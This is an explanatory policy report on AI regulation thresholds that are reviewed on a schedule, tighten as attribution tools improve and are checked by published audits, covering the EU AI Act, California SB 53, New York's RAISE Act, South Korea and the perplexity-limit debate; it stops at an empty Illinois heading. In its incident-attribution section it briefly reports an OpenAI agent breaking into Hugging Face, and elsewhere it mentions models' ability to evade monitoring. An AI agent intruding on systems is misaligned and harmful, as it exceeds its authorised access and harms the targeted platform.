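# Regularly reviewed AI thresholds that tighten as attribution tools improve, with published external audits

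## What is the proposal, and what does each part mean?

Regularly reviewed AI thresholds are numerical limits in AI regulation that a public body must reconsider on a fixed schedule, such as every two years. In the fullest version, the rules also require the limits to tighten as the technology for tracing AI improves, and independent auditors publish how well companies meet them.

The proposal has four parts. The law sets a threshold, a number that decides whether a duty applies to a company or whether the company has met it. A review clause requires a named body to reconsider the number at a fixed interval. Automatic tightening makes the number stricter as attribution tools improve, using a formula written in advance rather than a new decision. Attribution tools are methods for tracing an AI output, behaviour or incident to a cause, such as the data a model learned from or the system that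 produced a picture. Mandatory external audits check whether companies comply, and the public can read the results.

No enacted law contains all four parts of the proposal. They come from AI statutes, academic proposals and the regulation of other fields. The alternative is a static rule, whose threshold stays the same until the legislature amends it.

Suppose a statute requires the provider of an image generator to make its pictures traceable, and allows tracing to fail on at most 10 per cent of a test sample. Outside auditors draw the sample, run the test and publish the failure rate. Two years later, the audits show that widely available tools fail on only 3 per cent of pictures. A formula in the original statute then lowers the limit to, say, 5 per cent without a new vote by the legislature, whereas a static rule would have left it at 10 per cent.

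### The pacing problem and two ways to update a number

The design responds to a complaint older than generative AI, that technology changes faster than legislatures and agencies change rules. Lawyers call this the pacing problem. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert used the phrase in the subtitle of a book they edited in 2011, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) connects it with legal systems' tendency to react late and therefore ineffectively. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes lawmakers as having to choose between regulating before they have the facts and doing nothing. Vaguer drafting does not reliably solve this. Congress wrote the US Copyright Act of 1976 in technology-neutral language, but home video recorders and digital streaming still produced unforeseen disputes.

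Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on California's draft AI policy, expect any fixed numerical threshold to become wrong by default, possibly in two ways at once. Large models above the threshold may turn out to be manageable while their developers still carry the duties. Smaller models below it may become dangerous through more efficient training, or through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. The European Union's threshold for the most capable models dates from 2023, and in April Bertuzzi (2026), writing for the news service MLex, found that the European Commission had not committed to changing it.

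*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes two broad ways to keep such a number current. The law can set a value and have a regulator revise it, as in the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked. Or the law can define a value that adjusts automatically. For example, a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, could be set an order of magnitude below the highest-compute model in existence. If the largest model had taken 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and it would rise to 10^27 when somebody trained a model with 10^28.

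A regulator responsible for updating a threshold may fail to act, while a formula will keep changing it even after the quantity the formula follows has stopped mattering. For that reason, Heim and Koessler want regulators to keep the power to revise even a threshold that adjusts automatically. The four-part design likewise uses a formula for routine changes and a scheduled review to check the formula.

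### What the parts do for one another

Arnold and Bernardo name three obstacles to updating thresholds. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will stretch its powers, and agencies may lack the staff or knowledge to update well. Reviews at predictable intervals, with set procedures, ease the companies' fear. A purpose clause can ease the legislators' fear, for example by limiting future updates to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named risk. Choosing a competent body and funding it addresses the lack of capacity. A formula in the statute arguably eases the companies' and legislators' fears more than any procedure can, because everyone can read how far the threshold may move and on what evidence.

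*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares how four existing frameworks adapt: the EU's AI Act, the 2023 US executive order, China's interim measures on generative AI and the US standards institute NIST's risk framework. All four can change, but none specifies what information would prompt a change. It is unclear, for instance, what the EU would need to learn before it added an application to its high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues do not regard this as simply a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to fail in complex systems, and open-ended standards leave a regulator free to respond to surprises.

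Automatic tightening reflects the opposite view in that argument, but only for a single number. Whether this is wise depends on how well the number tracks the goal. A formula cannot detect when its metric has become the wrong one. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, therefore want lawmakers to be able to replace a metric as well as change its value. In the four-part design, the review serves this purpose.

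A formula also needs accurate inputs, and companies that report their own failure rates have a reason to distort them if those rates set the next limit. In an external audit, a body independent of the company examines it against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion. Here the threshold is the criterion, and the audit provides the measurement to compare with it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors of the leading developers need deep and secure access to non-public information, and that the public can receive a summarised or redacted report while the company's board, and in some cases the regulator, sees the full version. For automatic tightening, though, the public report has to include the measured figures, or outsiders could not check that the formula had worked properly.

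Publishing the audits also lets threshold reviewers use the results. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes a registry of audit results, partly to help regulators with enforcement and partly to provide evidence for setting standards. A body that reviews a threshold every two years could consult such a registry. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its software can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so the registry would have to be kept up to date.

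The closest published proposal is probably Mehta's (2026) *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which borrows from the Basel III rules on bank capital. Mehta scores each model that a laboratory uses internally by multiplying its effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously it acts and one for how many users and other systems it reaches. Models with high scores need stronger safeguards, including tighter network isolation, slower deployment and more independent audits. The safeguards tighten automatically when capabilities surge across the industry and relax when progress slows. This is a two-way rule, meaning that its threshold can move in either direction as the evidence changes, whereas a one-way rule can only become stricter. Mehta also schedules a review of the reporting template at least once a year. The scheme doesn't use attribution tools to decide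 when to tighten, and it would begin as a voluntary pilot.

Enacted laws contain smaller parts of the proposal. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes statutes in California, New York and Illinois that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) covers two more California acts, which set criteria for independent verification organisations and require a registry of AI auditors by 2029.

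### Scope thresholds and performance thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule. The regulator compares a quantity with a value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. This is a scope threshold, which decides who or what the law covers. The standard example is the AI Act's figure of 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

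A performance threshold sets how well a covered company or system must perform. Bommasani and colleagues cite one from another field, the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products, as a precedent for sorting AI systems by their measured properties. But a toy that exceeds the lead limit has failed the standard, whereas a model that exceeds the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP has broken no rule and only becomes subject to more duties. The AI counterpart to the lead limit would be the largest permitted share of untraceable outputs, as in the image-generator example.

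A developer can estimate training compute before training starts and prepare for the duties that follow, but nobody can measure how traceable a model's outputs are until it has produced some. A traceability figure would therefore make a poor early filter for deciding which models deserve attention.

### Four meanings of attribution

"Untraceable" has no fixed meaning until the law specifies what an output must be traced to. Researchers use "attribution" for at least four tasks.

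Data attribution traces a model's behaviour to the examples it learned from. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes methods for doing this. In the most direct one, researchers train a model on the full dataset, remove one example, train again and score the example by the difference in results. Retraining a large model for every example would take far too much computation, so most methods estimate the score. Some do this by calculating how a small change in the weight given to an example would alter the trained model.

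Component attribution scores how much each part of a model contributes to a behaviour. Researchers disturb a neuron, a layer or a larger circuit and measure how the output changes. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms that a trained network carries out, uses this kind of attribution. Zhang and colleagues consider it technically close to data attribution, since both rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations.

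The third task is to find the system that generated a given text or image. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) points out that detecting that an image is AI-generated is not enough to identify its source. Developers can embed a watermark during training or generation, but this requires control of the model and does not help with models already released without one. The alternative is fingerprinting, which looks for patterns in a model's outputs that no one added deliberately. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) reports that word-level patterns can separate major families of language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, but that the signal is sensitive to the prompt and generation settings.

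Incident attribution traces a harm to the system or party responsible. It matters most for AI agents, which browse, send messages and run code on someone's behalf. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), investigators need to know which system acted and under whose authority after an agent causes harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard. The victim can see what the agent did but not the account behind it, while the company hosting the model has logs tied to accounts but cannot see what happened outside its own systems. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but could not tell from the traffic who was behind it. The source was identified only when Hugging Face's investigation was connected to a separate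 one at OpenAI.

Chocron and colleagues propose to close the gap with canaries, which are distinctive signals such as an odd reference code in a support message. An authorised body plants a canary where the agent will read it, then asks the hosting company to search a narrow window of its logs for it. A match identifies the account. The method does not work for agents that run entirely on their operator's own machines.

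Identifying an account does not by itself identify the person responsible. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) defines this kind of accountability as a reliable path, subject to due process, from an agent's action to a definite legal principal, but adds that the principal may be a front for someone else. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares the task of identifying a principal to the identity checks that banks run on customers.

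These differences affect what a legislature could put into a formula. An auditor who generates a thousand images knows where they came from and can count how many the tool traces correctly. An auditor can stage a test incident in much the same way. With training data and internal components, the correct answer is usually not known in advance. The methods return graded scores, and checking a score may require retraining the model. A permitted share of untraceable outputs therefore makes most sense for attribution to a generating system, and a similar figure could work for staged incidents. For the other two kinds of attribution, the law would first have to define what counts as traced.

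### Which numbers better attribution can move

The argument for tightening a performance threshold is fairly direct if tools improve. A failure rate limit of 10 per cent may be the strictest anyone can meet or check in one year, but looser than necessary two years later. The legal limit is in the same units as the tool's measured failure rate, and lowering it makes it stricter.

None of this applies to a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler discuss the developments that should change it, and attribution tools are not among them. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since the same capability then takes less compute, but also a reason to raise it, since more small developers cross it and regulators have more firms to oversee. Cheaper hardware also puts more firms above the threshold, without making a model of a given size riskier. The balance between attack and defence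 matters too, as does society's ability to cope with failures.

Better attribution tools could affect the compute threshold indirectly, by improving knowledge of which models are dangerous or by helping society deal with the harm they do. But Heim and Koessler expect better knowledge to raise a precautionary threshold, because regulators would learn that some of the models it covered pose little risk. They also give society's growing ability to manage risks as a possible reason to raise it. A statute that automatically lowered its compute threshold whenever attribution tools improved could therefore extend its duties to more models when the evidence supported covering fewer.

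## How quickly does a fixed threshold go out of date?

A threshold for training compute can start to go out of date within two years. When the Biden administration wrote 10^26 FLOP into its 2023 executive order, no model on the market had used that much. The first to pass it was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. California now uses the same figure to define a frontier model. The number of models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP grew faster. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses counts of four models at the end of 2023 and about 30 in April 2025.

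### Two drifts in opposite directions

More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a fixed compute threshold, but growing training budgets are a reason to raise it, because they push more models above it. If more efficient algorithms cut the compute needed for a capability by a factor of g each year, a capability that took C operations at the start takes C/g^t after t years. For example, if efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP needs 10^25/9, or about 1.1 x 10^24, two years later. At that rate, the requirement falls tenfold roughly every 2.1 years.

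The answer is very sensitive to g. The research group Epoch AI studies software efficiency by combining data on training compute with its capabilities index, which puts many benchmark results on one scale. It then separates the gains from better software from the gains from bigger training runs. Epoch AI also finds that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the most recent two years it examined as over the two before. That growth includes progress from all causes, so its rate can't simply replace g. But as a stress test rather than an estimate, if efficiency gains had also doubled their pace, the threefold improvement would become ninefold, and the same capability would need only about 1.2 x 10^23 FLOP after two years.

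Some reductions don't follow a smooth curve. The Center for Data Innovation points to distillation, quantisation (storing a model's weights less precisely) and pruning (deleting weights that contribute little), all of which produce smaller models that keep much of a large model's behaviour. Reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a query, which a total for training compute doesn't include.

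For the second drift, Kumar and Manning cite growth of about four to five times a year in the compute developers use for frontier models. At that rate, a regulator would have to raise a 10^25 line to between 1.6 x 10^26 and 2.5 x 10^26 after two years to keep it equally far below the largest model. To keep it at the same level of capability, the regulator would have to lower it to 1.1 x 10^24. The two corrected lines differ by a factor of about 140 to 225.

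More frequent reviews would not close that gap, because the two regulators have different goals. Legislators have to specify in the statute whether the threshold should track a level of danger or a model's position relative to other models. If the threshold could only be lowered, the number of covered models would grow even faster than under a fixed threshold.

### How many models a line catches

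Kumar and Manning forecast the second drift up to 2028. They project that the total compute available for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assume that 40 per cent of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 per cent of training compute. The table gives the medians from 1,000 runs of the simulation.

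| Models caught (median forecast) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Within tenfold of the largest model, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The first two rows are cumulative, while the last counts only new releases. The medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026 and 48 in 2028, compared with a steady 15 or so for the relative threshold. The uncertainty is considerable, with 90 per cent intervals for the end of 2026 of 51 to 119 models above 10^25 and 12 to 38 above 10^26. Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to a database of notable models, so their medians are probably too low, though less so near the frontier.

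When run backwards, the method produced intervals that contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023. The evidence for 2026 is less complete. The Center for Data Innovation quotes an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which is broadly in line with the forecast. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, one of the leading developers added few models to the count above 10^26, and the true figure may be nearer the bottom of the forecast range.

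A law could cover fewer models than these totals, because some developers release only in countries where it doesn't apply. It could also cover more, since a company that modifies somebody else's model might acquire duties of its own.

The relative line in the last row is the self-adjusting kind that Heim and Koessler describe. A regulator could recalculate it every three months, for example. Its advantage is a predictable caseload, although the count in any one year can still be unexpectedly high or low. The observed counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11.

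A relative threshold can exempt dangerous models, because a model doesn't become safer when somebody else trains a bigger one. Suppose that models trained with 10^26 FLOP can give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and that the largest model then grows to 2 x 10^27. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's compute rises to 2 x 10^26, and a new 10^26 model falls outside the rules, even though better algorithms have probably made it more capable than earlier models trained with the same compute. Kumar and Manning therefore base the choice between absolute and relative thresholds on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. A relative threshold suits a regulator looking for capabilities that nobody has seen before, but it works badly for a known hazard.

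### The dispute over 10^25

In the United States, the argument over where to set a fixed threshold became a public dispute in late 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) had proposed federal duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets the same scope. Companies within that scope would have to test their models, publish the results, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security.

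David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is far too low. In a post of 17 October, which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He described a bill circulating in Congress as written by Anthropic and predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his concern that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so a safety rule would protect the incumbents. EconoTimes puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

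McCandlish's statement supports the lower figure. If most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold at that level misses most of a large developer's models from that year. Both sides can have their facts right, because the largest models may use around 10^27 FLOP while other very capable ones use less than a tenth of that, as one would expect if efficiency is improving quickly.

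Sacks's objection is much stronger against 10^25 on its own than against Anthropic's June proposal. A start-up that trained a model above the line but earned $50 million and spent $200 million on research would meet neither financial test. Amodei made a similar defence in August, saying that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour their smaller competitors (Fortune, 2026). Still, Sacks wrote "eventually", and the exemption will shrink as the AI market grows and more companies pass $500 million in revenue, unless the law adjusts that figure too. Anthropic itself expects the compute figure to go out of date. It notes in its proposal that the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later.

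### Spending and capability as alternatives

New York's frontier AI law originally included a floor of $100 million in compute costs, which the legislature removed in amendments in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation. A fixed dollar threshold loosens as chips become more efficient. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that AI chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If a chip's price stays the same, $100 million buys about 2.7 times as much computation after two years. If software also becomes three times as efficient each year, a developer could then stay under the limit with a model equivalent to one that would have cost about 24 times as much at the start.

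Thresholds can also be based on company revenue. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in start-ups that such rules might cover, favours revenue thresholds as a way to spare small developers. Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford compliance, but it is almost useless for judging what a model can do. Anthropic's proposal uses revenue only to judge who can afford compliance, alongside compute.

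Measuring capability directly would deal with the first drift, since a model that reaches a dangerous level would count however little compute it took to train. But a single benchmark becomes less useful as scores approach its maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. A legal threshold of 90 per cent would have seemed very demanding in 2020 but would now do little to distinguish one model from another.

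An index that combines many benchmarks lasts longer because it can keep adding harder ones, but it is imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch estimates that the frontier gains 16.6 points a year, so the interval is as wide as five months of progress. A regulator with a threshold of 155 could not have said confidently whether the model was above or below it. The number of models above a fixed score also keeps growing, as it does with a fixed compute threshold. And nobody can measure a model's score before training it, so an index would work better as a second test for models already above a compute threshold.

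### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability p to each token that comes next. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of -log p over all the tokens, so a lower figure means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. They would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes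 Pachocki's example of a milestone, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over one based on compute because it accounts for better pretraining methods as well as bigger training runs. A developer that reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute would still hit the limit.

The measure has fallen unevenly, though. OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that the measure changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. Cotra and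 Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that the measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A fall of 0.06 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Anyone who set a limit in 2025 would therefore have badly misjudged when developers would reach it.

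Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, chiefly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

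Kaplan's other two objections are that companies could respond by altering their training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model, and by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives an extreme example of the first tactic: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

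Ivanov also estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best such models overall. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75. If the leading companies' closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a perfectly enforced cap would at most halve the speed of progress. A scope threshold set at a fixed perplexity would go out of date about half as fast as the field advances.

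Other complaints look easier to fix. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them appear closer to any shared limit. Ivanov's calculation adjusts for this, and its result hardly changes with the kind of test text, such as code or web pages.

Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The second is close to what attribution tools are for, and Pachocki's milestones also depend on better ways to understand what models do. But better tools let developers go past a limit in Pachocki's scheme, while in the four-part design they make the limit stricter. The two schemes are compatible only if they apply to different numbers, so that better tools relax a cap on capability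 but raise the standard of traceability that every covered model must meet.

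## What do AI laws already say about reviews, thresholds and audits?

Legislators have enacted several parts of the four-part design, but in separate laws. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change a compute threshold without new legislation, California requires a yearly review of its definitions, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. None of these laws tightens a threshold automatically or ties one to attribution tools.

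| Instrument | Threshold | Who can change it | Scheduled review | External audit | Public documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Whole Act by August 2029, then every four years | Not required of model providers | List of models with systemic risk, summaries of training data |
| EU Code of Practice | Relies on the Act's | AI Office can update the text, companies choose whether to sign | At least every two years | No legal duty | Commission's assessment of the code |
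| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, $500 million revenue | Legislature | Yearly recommendations on the definitions | No | Safety frameworks, transparency reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's | Legislature, with a new office making implementing rules | Developers' frameworks, yearly | No | As in California |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Close to California's | Legislature | Developers' frameworks, yearly | Yearly from 2028 | As in California, plus information on audit results |

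Every figure in the table is a scope threshold. All of them can go up or down, but only the Commission clearly has the power to change one without a new statute.

### The EU's compute threshold

The AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold creates a presumption that can be overturned. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and the provider can ask for a reassessment six months later. These procedures correct a badly placed threshold one model at a time, which is manageable for a handful of models but would be laborious for the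 77 that Kumar and Manning's median forecast puts above the threshold by the end of 2026.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission does this by delegated act, a binding rule made under powers granted in the statute. The Article sets no date, so in practice the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

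The Article also doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Its two examples of relevant developments are better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Keeping up with the state of the art could mean raising the threshold to follow the largest models or lowering it as algorithms improve. A company planning its next training run can't tell from the text whether a revision would bring it into scope or remove it.

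Once the Commission decides to change a threshold, the change could take effect fairly quickly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets out the current procedure. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to the delegated act that changes the threshold, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years from August 2024, then renews for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time. These checks are a fairly strong answer to Arnold and Bernardo's worry about agencies stretching their powers.

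The review duties in Article 112 are much less useful for the compute threshold. Each year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on the headings of the high-risk list, the transparency rules and the system of supervision. It must also publish a report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. None of these duties mentions the compute threshold by name. If the compute behind the largest models keeps growing four to five times a year, it will increase between 256-fold and 625-fold in the four years between general reviews. The closest thing to a deadline for the threshold is a separate report on the Commission's delegated powers, due nine months before the first five-year period ends, or around November 2028.

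The EU's July amendments banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and left the 10^25 threshold and Article 112 unchanged. They also postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. Automatic tightening would face the same problem if its formula relied on a standard test of attribution tools that the standards bodies had not finished writing. The statute would need a default for that case, such as keeping the existing threshold.

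Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It does not require outsiders to do this. Independent bodies must test some high-risk systems before sale, and the July amendments allow but do not require the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, to appoint its own external auditors. That power covers AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and on binding commitments, but it does not have to publish the auditors' findings.

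### The two-year Code of Practice

The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out ways for model providers to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will review it at least every two years and may propose a simpler process for updates. The AI Office can revise the text sooner if the technology or the risks change. The final Code appeared in July 2025, so the first review should come by July 2027.

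A stricter edition would not bind anyone automatically. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Office will share any new text with the signatories and invite them to sign it, and that a company can withdraw its signature at any time. A company that withdraws must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signing is the simpler way to demonstrate compliance, so companies have some reason to stay.

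The Code could include performance thresholds as well as general commitments. Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office must aim for codes that include key performance indicators where appropriate, and for participants to report regularly on their results. An indicator for traceable outputs, reviewed every two years, would be a voluntary version of much of the four-part design. Before July 2026, the Commission also had the power to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU, but the new wording of Article 56 removes that power. The Commission can still impose common rules on all providers if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, but an outdated indicator alone might not be enough to justify this.

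### California's yearly review

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has the most specific review clause of these laws. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, the act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update these definitions.

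The statute also specifies for the department that "frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of development, and that "large frontier developer" should cover developers with ample resources. California has thus chosen to target models by their position relative to others rather than by a fixed level of danger, a question the EU left open. As training runs grow, this aim supports a higher compute figure. But the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and it left that problem to additional legislation.

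In making its recommendations, the department has to consider:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and public bodies
- whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them
- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify who is covered

A compute threshold gives early warning, unlike a capability score. The instruction that could matter most requires the department to align its definition with any that federal law adopts, as far as this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress enacted the 10^25 FLOP threshold that Anthropic has proposed, the department might have to recommend a threshold one-tenth of today's, even though its mandate to follow the frontier would be a reason to raise it.

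The department's report can only recommend changes to the legislature, which would have to pass a bill to make them. The EU can make changes itself but has no deadline. Combining California's deadline with the EU's power to act would produce something close to the review clause in the four-part design, though a person would still have to decide on each change.

SB 53 leaves companies to write their own performance thresholds. A large developer must publish a safety framework that defines its thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, and describes how it will reduce the risk. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. A company can therefore loosen its thresholds as long as it publicly explains why. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about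 whether it follows the framework.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents this as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. Companies know most about their models, so they are trusted to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the means to check their claims. Gathering evidence first is sensible if nobody yet knows what numbers a statute should contain. But the public will see only part of that evidence. Developers can redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish, and their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From 2027, that office will publish yearly summaries of safety incidents without naming companies.

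### New York and South Korea

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was broader before it was amended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the act close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

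The main difference for thresholds is the regulator, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says the office can adopt regulations to implement the Act as needed. Such a power doesn't normally extend to changing a number in a statute's definitions, so a new compute figure would probably still require a vote in the legislature. But the office could plausibly specify how developers count their compute or how much detail their reports need, which would make the law more or less demanding without changing the threshold.

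South Korea sets its AI compute threshold by presidential decree, so the government can raise or lower it without asking the National Assembly to amend the law. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on companies whose systems exceed the threshold, currently 10^26 FLOP of training compute. These companies must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report to the science ministry on what they have done. This arrangement is simpler than the EU's but offers less protection against a government changing the threshold for political reasons.

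### Outside audits in Illinois

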